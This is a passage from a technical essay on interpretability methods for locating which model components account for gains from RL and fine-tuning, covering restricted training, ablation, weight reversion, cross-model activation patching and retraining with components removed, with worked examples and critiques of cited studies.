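The recovered share is misleading in the last row. Full training made the 4-billion-parameter model worse at unfamiliar programming problems, while training only the top half of the heads made it 6.7 points better. The formula gives a share of about −2.5, which looks as if training those heads failed. Reporting the three scores is safer whenever full training gains only a few points.

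The second row is more informative about what the ranking can predict. Training the top half, the heads with the highest gradient norms, worked best on instructions like those in training. It took the 4-billion-parameter model from 50.5% to 60.7%, while training the bottom half took it only to 52.5%. This advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar instructions in IFBench, where all three halves ended within 0.3 points of one another.

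Training half of the heads isn't always enough, either. In Mistral-7B, the largest model that Shi and colleagues trained, training all the heads raised the IFBench score from 18.3% to 25.3%. Training only the top half raised it to 21.0%, which is 39% of that gain.

### Why the shares do not divide the credit

The top and bottom halves don't overlap, and together they contain all of the model's attention heads. On the first maths test in the 4-billion-parameter model, their shares add up to 1.45, but training all the heads together recovered only 0.82.

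If the two halves contributed separately, their shares would add up to the share for all the heads. Their sum is larger, which suggests that each half can produce some of the same improvement, and that training both together gains that improvement only once. This is the training version of the OR model, in which either of two components is sufficient and neither is necessary. It would be wrong to credit the top half with 92% of the gain, because the same reasoning would credit the bottom half with 53%.

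A researcher can also ask how much of the gain requires a change to the component. If $N$ is everything that training may change, freezing $S$ and training the rest leaves a shortfall of

$$1 - R(N \setminus S)$$

The results from Shi and colleagues allow this calculation if $N$ is the set of attention heads and the denominator is the 12.9-point gain from training all of them. Training only the bottom half gave a gain of 8.4 points, or 65% of the total, so only about 35% of the gain required changing the top half. Training only the top half gave a gain of 14.5 points, more than training all the heads, so none of the gain required changing the bottom half.

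A much older experiment suggests that learning in neural networks can generally take place in different components. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) trained translation models from scratch, but froze one of the three main kinds of component at random values: the embeddings (the starting vectors for each token), the attention modules or the MLPs. Translation quality fell by only 1.1% to 2%, whichever kind was frozen. Each kind seems dispensable when the other two can learn to compensate. According to the paper, this depends on the task, and in language modelling most of the learning took place in the embeddings.

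### A good place to make a change

Even if only one component could produce the gain, the computation behind the ability might happen elsewhere in the model. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and two components, A and B, change the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". A computes the right answer from the question, and adds 1 if it is yes or subtracts 1 if it is no. B always subtracts 2. The base model therefore always answers no, and is right half the time.

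| Model | Lead when "yes" is right | Lead when "no" is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A gives ±1, B gives −2) | −1 | −3 | 50% |
| Only B trained (B gives 0) | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| Only A trained (A gives ±3) | +1 | −5 | 100% |

Both components have a recovered share of 1, so training B alone works as well as training A alone. But B has no information about the question, and only A distinguishes the two kinds. Once training has set B's output to zero, ablating B with zeros changes nothing, while ablating A leaves the model guessing.

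Researchers met this problem in knowledge editing before they met it in RL. Causal tracing, which restores a component's original output after erasing the subject of a prompt, had appeared to show which layers store a fact, so developers of editing methods used it to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of MLP layer affected how well an edit replaced one fact with another, but that tracing results didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

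One can check whether RL shows the same split by comparing the layers that matter most under ablation with the layers that train best. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ablated each layer in turn by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's answers and one trained by RL.

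The critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, so it hadn't broken down completely. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drop from removing any one layer was between 10% and 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on specialised layers and recall does not, but part of the difference could arise because one mistake can ruin a long solution. They also used only zero ablation, which can exaggerate a layer's importance.

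The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model. They were already critical before RL, so their importance under ablation can't explain why the RL-trained version is better. Ablating the trained model mostly detects what the base model already relied on. Nepal and colleagues take the result to mean that post-training refines the model without reorganising these layers. That seems reasonable, but a layer can stay critical even if RL changes what it computes.

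The critical layers don't seem to be the ones that train best. Layer 23 is near the end of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, while Zhang and colleagues found the most trainable layers in the middle. Shi and colleagues quote that work's rankings of five candidate layers for each of the Qwen3 base models. The best two were layers 10 and 12 of 28 in the smallest model, and between 14 and 16 of 36 in the two larger ones. The comparison is indirect because nobody ablated and trained the same layers of the same model. Llama's critical layers are in the middle, but the single-layer training experiments didn't include a Llama model.

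The contrast is clearer at the start of the network. Removing layer 1 from the Qwen models, or the first two layers from the Llama models, left them unable to write coherent text. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that layers near the input contribute much less than middle layers when trained alone. This may be because a middle layer can use information that earlier layers have extracted, and many later layers can then act on what it changes.

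The two studies also differ in how specific their heads seem to be to maths. The maths heads that Bair and colleagues found by ablation had little effect on general benchmarks. Shi and colleagues ranked heads by gradient norm separately for maths, code and instruction following, and the rank correlations between tasks were between 0.88 and 0.96. The top heads for maths are mostly the same as those for code. They may be good places to train for almost any task, so a high recovered share on maths is poor evidence that they specialise in maths.

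A paper may claim that a behaviour is located in a component when its experiment only tested the effect of training that component. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that training only the middle layers beat a standard efficient fine-tuning method by up to 10.2% on GSM8K, and described effective alignment as "architecturally localized". The result supports a recommendation about which layers to train, but showing that the trained behaviour is located in those layers would take further evidence, such as ablating them in the trained model and comparing the effect with that of ablating other layers.

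### What the gain consists of

A component can recover most of a gain without improving the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran RL on a single maths problem and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Correcting the format of the answers accounted for 29.0 of those 37.6 points. A component that learned only the format would therefore have had a recovered share of 0.77 without any improvement in mathematics.

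*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar in short RL runs. Strict accuracy, which depends on the rewarded answer format, rose with the reward, while a more lenient measure of accuracy was fairly stable. The paper also looked for learned features whose average activation rose and fell with the reward during training. The strongest example it gives, with a correlation of 0.93, responded to paragraph breaks, and two others at 0.88 responded to line breaks and section headings. A search for the features behind the improvement could therefore find ones that help the model lay out its answer.

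Answer length is another possible source of the gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the reported gains to mismatched token budgets, the limits on how much a model may write. Shi and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. If the base model often reached this limit, a component could raise the score just by making the model finish sooner. Scoring the base model again with a larger limit would show how much of the gain this explains.

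Some gains do involve the reasoning itself but depend on very few token choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model answer 120 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models disagreed, at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the RL-trained model, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Each substitution also affected the text that followed, because the base model continued from the new token. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

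This may help explain why so many different components have high recovered shares. If a gain depends on changing a small number of choices, a component needs only enough influence on the output to change them. Many heads and layers write to the residual stream and could learn to do this while the rest of the model does the mathematics as before. This is a hypothesis, since the token experiment didn't train individual components. Researchers could test it by training several components separately and checking whether the resulting models make the same new choices at the same points.

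A more basic problem is that RL can improve a model even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RL with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 21 points on MATH-500, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so the researchers suggest that training brings out useful habits the Qwen model already had.

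Training one component of a Qwen model could therefore recover much of the gain even if the reward taught it nothing about which answers are right. This matters for restricted training because Zhang and colleagues used only Qwen models, and Shi and colleagues used them for all their maths experiments. A simple control would be to train the same component with random rewards. If that recovers nearly as much of the gain, training the component can bring out an existing habit, and the gain isn't evidence that the component learned to solve more problems.

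### Learning rates, sampled answers and chance

Restricted and full training also need equally good settings. For the Qwen models, Shi and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ when training only the heads and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for full training. They chose the lower rate because full training changes far more weights, but the denominator of the recovered share then depends on that choice. If a better rate had raised the fully trained 4-billion-parameter model's score from 58.2% to 61%, the top half's share would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.78.

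The learning rate is a less convincing explanation of the difference between the halves. The bottom half has smaller gradients, so it might have needed a higher learning rate. Shi and colleagues tried rates of up to $7 \times 10^{-6}$ for these heads, which sometimes helped, but the top half still generally performed better. They add that their optimiser, Adam, rescales updates and would cancel out a difference in overall gradient size alone.

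Another confound is specific to RL, where each model learns from its own answers. Two runs share only the questions, so a component that improves slightly faster at first will soon be learning from different data.

The effect can be large when the model seldom succeeds. Shi and colleagues sampled four answers per question. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance of a mix of right and wrong answers, which methods such as GRPO need in order to learn, is

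$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

The chance of getting a learning signal from a question is about 19% when the model's success rate $p$ is 0.05, and about 48% when $p = 0.15$. Suppose training one component quickly raises the success rate on hard questions from 5% to 15%, while training another leaves it at 5%. The first run then gets a learning signal from these questions two and a half times as often. The final scores may therefore exaggerate an initially small difference between the components.

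The source of the answers also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, about as many as RL often does. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged in two models. So the small subnetworks seem to result mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, and they aren't good evidence that RL selectively changes the weights that matter for a task.

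Scores also vary substantially by chance between runs. Shi and colleagues report the spread over three "rollout seeds" for the top and bottom halves only. They tested each model by always taking its most likely next token, so repeating the test should give the same score, and the spread probably reflects three training runs that sampled different answers. For the top half of the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation on the first maths test was 2.8 points, or 0.18 of the full gain. One top-half run, which they later trained on a second task, scored 59.3%, a recovered share of 1.07.

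The scores for full training and the random half have no such spread, so they seem to come from single runs. In the smaller model, the random half beat the top half by 1.9 points on the first test. That lead could easily be due to chance, because the test has 1,000 questions and a sampling error of about 1.5 points before any variation in training. The top half's advantage over the bottom half is better supported, because it appeared on both kinds of test for every model and task that Shi and colleagues tried.

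Searching for the best component also introduces bias. If someone trains each of 36 layers once and reports the highest share, luck will usually have helped the top layer. If all 36 layers were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard deviations above the average. Luck alone is unlikely to explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because their ranking of layers was similar across tasks and algorithms. But it could explain some of the cases where one layer beat full training. Retraining the top layer with new seeds would remove the bias.

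The recovered share is even noisier because it divides one noisy gain by another. In the token-substitution experiment, it was 92.1% on two years of AIME problems and 87.7% on two other years. The 95% confidence interval for this 4.4-percentage-point difference runs from −32 to +41 points.

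## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Restricted training shows what a component could have learned by itself. To find out what ordinary fine-tuning did, a researcher can train the model without restrictions and compare it before and after.

Ablating a component in the trained model tests whether the model uses it, which is easy to confuse with whether the change in the component explains the gain. Ablation alone doesn't test the second claim. That change could also be either in the component's weights or only in its activations, since training can alter the inputs it receives from earlier components.

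Suppose component E sends a number to component A, which doubles it, and component B always subtracts 3. The right answer's lead is A's output minus 3. Training raises E's output from 1 to 2 but doesn't change how A or B works.

| Model | E | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Trained | 2 | 4 | −3 | +1 |
| Trained, A set to zero | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Trained, A's old weights restored | 2 | 4 | −3 | +1 |
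| Trained, A's output copied from the base model | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The trained model gets the answer wrong without A, so it uses A. Restoring A's weights from before fine-tuning has no effect, because training never changed them. Replacing A's output with its output from before fine-tuning removes the whole gain, so the gain depends on a change in A's activation, which results from changed weights in E. Ablating A would also lower the base model's lead, from −1 to −3, which suggests that the ablation result does not measure what training changed.

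### Heads that emerge during training

*Thinking Sparks!* examines how training changes a model's circuits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, once by supervised fine-tuning and twice by GRPO, and built a circuit every 100 steps. For each circuit, they compared a text in the model's own style with one in a contrasting style. They scored each connection between components by how much its value differed between the texts, multiplied by how sensitive the output was to that value. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and dropped those that scored below 0.1. They called an attention head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

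Supervised fine-tuning produced 34 emergent heads. About half appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. GRPO produced 19 on one dataset and 20 on another, and heads kept entering and leaving the circuit during training. The number doing so rose and fell with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search in which GRPO adds heads and removes those that don't raise the reward. But a head would also enter and leave the circuit if its score fluctuated around the cut-off. The learning rate in the main GRPO run was one-fortieth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, which could partly explain why fewer heads emerged.

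The cut-off can make a small change look like a new function. Suppose a head has one connection, which scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 afterwards. The paper measures changes in importance by dividing the difference between the two scores by their sum, which here would give 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. But it applies the cut-off first, so the 0.09 counts as 0 and the result is 1, the same as for a head that did nothing before training.

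The base and trained models also received different texts. For the base model, the main text was an answer in its own style, such as one that opens "To determine", and the contrasting text was a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, the researchers swapped the two. A head that responds to informal reasoning could therefore appear in the trained model's circuit because the text changed, even if the base model would have used that head the same way.

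Ablation could show whether the heads are newly functional, but the results are mixed. The researchers set five to ten heads to zero in two models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two maths competitions.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
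| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a factual-recall circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and removing the emergent heads from the smaller model lowered its score by one problem. On AMC, removing the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the score more than removing the emergent ones. The larger model's accuracy on AIME rose whichever heads the researchers removed.

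If a head became functional only during fine-tuning, ablating it in the base model should have little effect. The researchers also set the reasoning heads to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 13.3% to 9.0% on AIME 2024 and from 38.5% to 35.6% on AMC. These drops are small, but they don't suggest that the heads had no function before fine-tuning.

The most dramatic result is that removing about ten heads that emerged under supervised fine-tuning reduces scores on three benchmarks to almost zero. The paper compares these scores with those of the intact base model. If the heads were removed from the base model, that model already depended on them before fine-tuning. If they were removed from the fine-tuned model, the paper needs to compare the scores with those of the intact fine-tuned model. The collapse also may not be specific to emergent heads, because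 removing the factual-recall heads had the same effect on the smaller distilled model.

In a pilot test with mean ablation, removing either five reasoning heads or five base-model heads lowered AMC accuracy from about 60% to about 50%. The researchers concluded that mean ablation was poor at distinguishing the two groups and used zero ablation instead. But the groups may matter about equally, and some of the differences under zero ablation may arise because zero is an unnatural value for a head's output.

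The paper reports an experiment on the base model that scaled the outputs of heads that emerged under GRPO. If GRPO improved the model by strengthening these heads, amplifying them should raise accuracy and weakening them should lower it. But for one group of these heads, multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56.0% to 60.2%, and halving them raised it to 63.0%. Both changes lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%. These heads can affect performance, but the results don't support this explanation of GRPO's gain.

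### Undoing and keeping parts of the update

A more direct way to test the change in a component is to undo part of the update. Reversion starts with the trained model and restores one component's old weights. Retention keeps only that component's new weights and restores the old weights everywhere else. Neither involves further training, so both test the update that full fine-tuning actually made.

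Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, applied both methods to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Supervised training on labelled images changed only the last six blocks of the image network. Within each attention module, they separated the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, from the value and output weights, which determine what it outputs. For each update, they measured the accuracy lost when they undid it and the recovered share when they kept only that update.

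One task was to classify synthetic financial charts by 13 concepts, such as "double top". Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%.

| Update on the charts task | Recovery when kept alone | Cost when undone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, value and output | 0.808 | 0.0 |
| Attention, query and key | 0.337 | 1.2 |
| MLP | 0.989 | 1.4 |

Reverting any one of the three updates has little effect, but retaining only the MLP update, or only most of the attention update, recovers almost the whole gain. The researchers had originally predicted that reverting the value-output update would do little harm and that retaining it alone would recover at most a quarter of the gain. The second prediction failed in all five of their settings.

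The OR model predicts this pattern. Undoing the MLP update leaves all of the attention updates in place, along with updates to some normalisation weights, which recover nothing by themselves. The drop of 1.4 points therefore means that the attention updates together recover 0.983 of the gain. The MLP update alone recovers 0.989, so either group can nearly replace the other.

A component's measured contribution therefore depends on which other updates are already in place, so neither 0.808 nor 0.989 can be read as a component's fixed contribution. The value-output update adds 69 points if it is the first added to the base model and nothing if it is the last, and both figures are correct. As with the two halves of the attention heads, the recoveries sum to more than 1 (here, 2.13).

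Some of this redundancy comes from measuring accuracy. Suppose the right class starts 3 points behind its nearest rival and each of two updates raises its score by 4. Either update is enough to put it in front, although each supplies only half the rise. Liao and colleagues also measured the margin between the right class and its nearest rival. When they undid the value-output update on the charts task, accuracy stayed at 98.5% but the average margin fell from 7.58 to 6.06. Across their five settings, the three groups' recoveries sum to 1.30–2.18 for accuracy but only 0.84–1.12 for the margin. So the updates seem to make largely separate contributions to the margin, and much of the overlap appears only when each answer counts as right or wrong.

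The redundancy was also weaker on harder tasks. In this table, "attention" means only the value-output update, and drops in performance are again in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Attention only | MLP only | Cost of undoing attention | Cost of undoing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 47.0 to 97.7 | 0.869 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7 to 99.0 | 0.547 | 0.862 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
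| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 to 97.4 | 0.438 | 0.808 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 to 74.3 | 0.428 | 0.682 | 6.1 | 12.7 |

Retention needs a random control, just as ablation does. Liao and colleagues kept random sets of weight changes, matched to the value-output update in the number of weights per layer. On the charts task, the random sets recovered 0.555 of the improvement in loss, compared with 0.745 for the value-output weights. In every setting, the value-output weights recovered between 0.19 and 0.29 more than the random sets. The choice of weights matters, but on most tasks almost any set of that size would have produced more than half of the recovery. The control doesn't match the magnitude of the weight changes, which could explain part of the difference.

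The same calculation can be done for one language model trained by RL. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* divides a GRPO update to Qwen3-8B into two groups, the matrices that write into the residual stream and all the others. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems was 18.9% before RL and 43.1% after it. Keeping only the update to the writing matrices gave 25.0%, a recovery of 0.25, and keeping only the rest gave 34.3%, a recovery of 0.64. The recoveries sum to 0.89, so they show no sign of the redundancy found in CLIP. However, the groups differ from those used for CLIP, and accuracy was far from its ceiling. This is one training run, but it is a reason not to assume that the CLIP results carry over to RL.

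### Moving activations between models

Researchers can't find a change like the one in A's output, in this section's opening example, by editing weights. Instead, they can run both models on the same text and copy a component's activation from one to the other. This is activation patching with a second model, rather than a second input, as the source.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues introduced this version in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, in Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it, some trained on mathematics. Largely the same circuit did the tracking in all the models, and its parts played roughly the same roles. When they ran the circuit from the original model inside the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole original model. They then patched activations between models, a method they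 call cross-model activation patching, and traced the gain mainly to better handling of information about the correct object's position.

*Thinking Sparks!* attributes its different conclusion to a different task and type of training. The methods also differ. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still worked in the new model, while *Thinking Sparks!* compared lists of heads that had passed a threshold. An old circuit can keep working, and even improve, while new heads pass the threshold.

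*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* uses cross-model patching to study a gain from RL. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly, depending on the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in its direct mode and suspected that the gain came mostly from the model partly returning to its reasoning mode.

To test this, they had the original model read the same answers after each of the two prompts. At every layer, they took the average difference between the resulting activations and seven further directions that captured most of the remaining difference. These eight directions form a subspace that separates the two modes. They then let one model, the target, write an answer while the other, the source, read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, they replaced only the target's activation within the subspace:

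$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. In this experiment, the original model solved 18.9% of the AIME problems and the RL-trained model solved 41.1%, a gain of 22.2 points.

| Eight directions exchanged | Gain removed from the RL-trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
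|---|---|---|
| Those that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Those along which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The evidence is stronger for removal than for transfer. With 180 answers per condition, exchanging the mode subspace left the RL-trained model with 21 fewer correct answers than exchanging the directions of greatest variation did, a comparison the researchers had chosen in advance. The difference in the other direction, which tests transfer, was only 10 answers and could easily be chance.

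They also patched single heads, this time measuring how far the original model's activations moved towards the reasoning mode on fixed text. In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift that RL had caused, and it produced the same percentage on answers that hadn't been used to select it. This head is also among the 0.2% of heads that attend most to the empty reasoning block in the direct-mode prompt, so the change passes through a head that already attended to the signal for the mode. The effects of all the patched heads add up to 2.5 times the total shift in Qwen3-8B and −0.4 times in the smallest model, so the 44% can't be treated as this head's share of the credit. They also didn't measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on this head.

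The same study gives a real example of activations changing without a relevant change in the weights that write them. The researchers deleted the part of the RL update that writes directly into the mode subspace, and accuracy hardly changed (43.5%, compared with 43.1% for the full update). More than 99% of the shift towards the reasoning mode came from unchanged weights in later modules acting on changed inputs, as with component A. The researchers note that this is common when a small update passes through a large network, so it isn't evidence for their theory about modes.

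*Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction. According to the paper, activation patching finds where information starts to affect behaviour, such as in a module that collects and passes on signals, but finding the weights responsible requires moving weights between the models.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's hidden states between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, and interprets the effect as that layer's causal contribution. But a hidden state normally contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so this method can credit a layer with the effects of earlier ones. If training had changed only layer 3, swapping the full state after layer 20 would still transfer the change. A fairer test of layer 20 would swap only the vectors that its own modules add, although even these may differ between the models because the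 modules receive different inputs.

The result can also depend on which subspace is patched. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model. Patching the coordinates in a "Fourier plane", a part of the activations with an interpretable geometry, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the plane by itself accounted for little of the gain from fine-tuning. Patching along the main directions in which the two models' activations differed raised accuracy to 73.0%, and 16 such directions were enough to recover 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The success of the second patch is less surprising, since the researchers chose its directions to capture the difference between the models.

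### Testing whether the activations are compatible

Cross-model patching assumes that the receiving model uses the copied activations in the same way as the source model. Suppose a base model represents plural subjects with a positive activation value, while a fine-tuned model represents them with a negative value and its later layers have adjusted to the change. Both models produce the right verb form every time. Patching the value from one model into the other would make the receiving model produce the wrong form every time, and a researcher might conclude that training had changed something important.

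Two models that share a starting point and differ by a small update are probably more compatible than this, but there is evidence against assuming so. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between base models and versions trained by supervised fine-tuning. In one model family, copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 12 changed the score under study to −0.48, overshooting the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. The paper concludes that such hybrids "produce effects of their own".

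A first check is therefore whether the hybrid's behaviour lies between that of the two models. Swapping the mode subspace passes this check. The original model's answers averaged 2,700 tokens and the RL-trained model's 7,000, while the two hybrids' averaged 4,200 and 4,500, and every answer finished within the limit. Swapping a random subspace of the same size also did no harm, but this is a weaker check because random directions may contain little of the difference between the models.

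Another check is to test the hybrid on something that the patch shouldn't affect. The LessWrong post *function vectors as a model diffing tool* patched 17 heads from a clean model into a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The number of safe answers to 36 new medical questions rose from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the clean model. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, stayed at 100%. That rules out a general breakdown, but a test this easy for the model would probably miss milder damage.

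*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) goes further by testing how the later layers depend on the earlier ones. It installs a trained model's late layers twice, once after the base model's earlier computation and once after the trained model's own. If $Y(e, l)$ is the result with early layers $e$ and late layers $l$, where 0 means base and 1 means trained, the quantity of interest is

$$\big[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

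For example, suppose the base model scores 40% and the trained model scores 70%. A hybrid with the base model's early layers and the trained late layers scores 45%, and one with the trained early layers and the base model's late layers scores 50%. The trained late layers then add 20 points when the early layers are trained, but only 5 when the early layers come from the base model. This 15-point difference could arise because the trained late layers learned to use information that only the trained early layers supply, or because they can no longer process the base model's activations properly. In either case the difference depends on both halves of the model, so a patch that moves only one half can't assign it to a component.

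## Retraining with the component removed

Ablation, reversion and cross-model patching are all applied to an already trained model. They can show that this model relies on a component, but the same training might have produced an equally good model without it. To find out, a researcher can ablate the component in the base model, keep it ablated throughout training, and see whether the gain still appears.

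The claim that a trained model relies on a component is about one set of weights, while the claim that no model trained the same way could do without it covers every possible run of the training procedure. One successful run without the component refutes the second claim. A failed run supports it but doesn't prove it, because longer training or a different random seed might have succeeded.

The test also differs from freezing a component's weights, as in restricted training. A frozen component still carries out its original computation, so freezing tests whether the component has to change, while ablation tests whether it has to be there. The component must stay ablated throughout training, because later updates can rebuild it if its weights are set to zero only once at the start.

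### Five measurements

The full design needs five scores. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Component intact | Component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 38 |
| After ordinary RL | 60 | 45 |
| After RL with the component ablated throughout | n/a | 58 |

Ablating the component lowers the base model's score by 2 points and the RL-trained model's by 15, so RL made the model 13 points more dependent on it. But training without the component raises the score from 38 to 58, the same 20-point gain as training with it. A researcher who had only the first four scores could miss this and credit the component with 13 of the 20 points.

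Two ratios separate these facts:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{45-38}{60-40} = 0.35 \qquad\qquad \text{attainable share} = \frac{58-38}{60-40} = 1$$

The surviving share is the fraction of the gain that remains when the researcher ablates the component after training. The attainable share is the fraction that training can produce with the component removed from the start.

The component in the example is a replaceable route, because RL improved the model largely through it but could have used others. Three rival explanations predict different scores.

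| Explanation | Base | Base, ablated | RL | RL, then ablated | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole route | 40 | 38 | 60 | 38 | 38 |
| Replaceable route | 40 | 38 | 60 | 45 | 58 |
| General damage | 40 | 25 | 60 | 45 | 45 to 60 |
| Aid to learning only | 40 | 38 | 60 | 58 | 38 |

If the component is the sole route to the gain, ablating it after training removes the whole gain, and training without it produces none. If ablation does general damage, the base model should lose about as much as the trained one. Training without the component should then gain at least the usual 20 points, reaching 45, and the score could approach 60 if training also repairs the damage. If the component only aids learning, ablating it after training has little effect but training without it fails, which is the opposite of the pattern for a replaceable route.

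Real results will often fall between these rows. For example, a score of 48 after training without the component would mean that other components can supply half of the gain. The researcher should repeat the fifth measurement with matched random components ablated instead. If those runs also end at 58, the two-point shortfall from 60 comes from losing some capacity, not from losing this component in particular.

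The design is uninformative about components that the base model cannot work without. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models could not write coherent text without layer 1. RL would have almost no right answers to reward in such a model, so all three scores with the layer ablated would be close to zero. That pattern would fit equally well whether the layer computes the answers or is merely needed for the model to produce coherent text.

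### Relearning after removal

The older experiments remove part of a network that has already learned the task, then train the rest further. Recovery should be easier than in the five-score design, because the rest of the network has also learned the task.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 layers of filters that detect visual patterns. They removed 25% of the filters from one of the two layers where ablation did the most harm, then retrained the network on its original images for five epochs (passes through the data), keeping the layers nearer the input frozen. After one epoch, the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) was within 1 percentage point of the original.

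They also repeated the cycle on one copy of the network, each time removing a random 25% of the layer's filters and retraining for at least five epochs. Some draws included filters that had already been removed, so the damage grew gradually. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the retrained network was still within 4 points of its original accuracy. Most of the filters in an important layer were therefore replaceable, but the experiment doesn't test whether the whole layer was.

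Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran a similar experiment on small language models they had fine-tuned for three epochs to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, removed the top half, and retrained the models for up to eight epochs. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right.

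| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Removing the neurons destroyed almost all of DistilBERT's ability to label names, but two epochs of retraining restored 98% of what the model had lost. The ablation alone would have suggested that the model needed these neurons for this task.

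The random control makes the result harder to interpret. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more than four times as much damage as removing the place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery from random removal as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to neurons for a concept, but the model also had more damage to recover from after random removal. Removing any half of a model's neurons does severe damage, so some of DistilBERT's collapse may be due to the number of neurons removed rather than what they represented.

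DistilGPT2 also ended above its starting score, at 0.507 compared with 0.434. Removing useful neurons is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The original model had three epochs of fine-tuning and the pruned model had eleven in total, so the original may have needed more training. A fair comparison would give an intact copy the same eight extra epochs.

Lo and colleagues also traced which neurons took on the ability after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. The neurons that ranked highly for place names after retraining had often responded to related words before it, which suggests that relearning builds on neurons that already respond to similar words. This evidence is limited because it relies on a ranking. Once the researchers remove the top half of the neurons, some of the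 remaining ones must move to the top even if they haven't changed.

### Removing a component from the start

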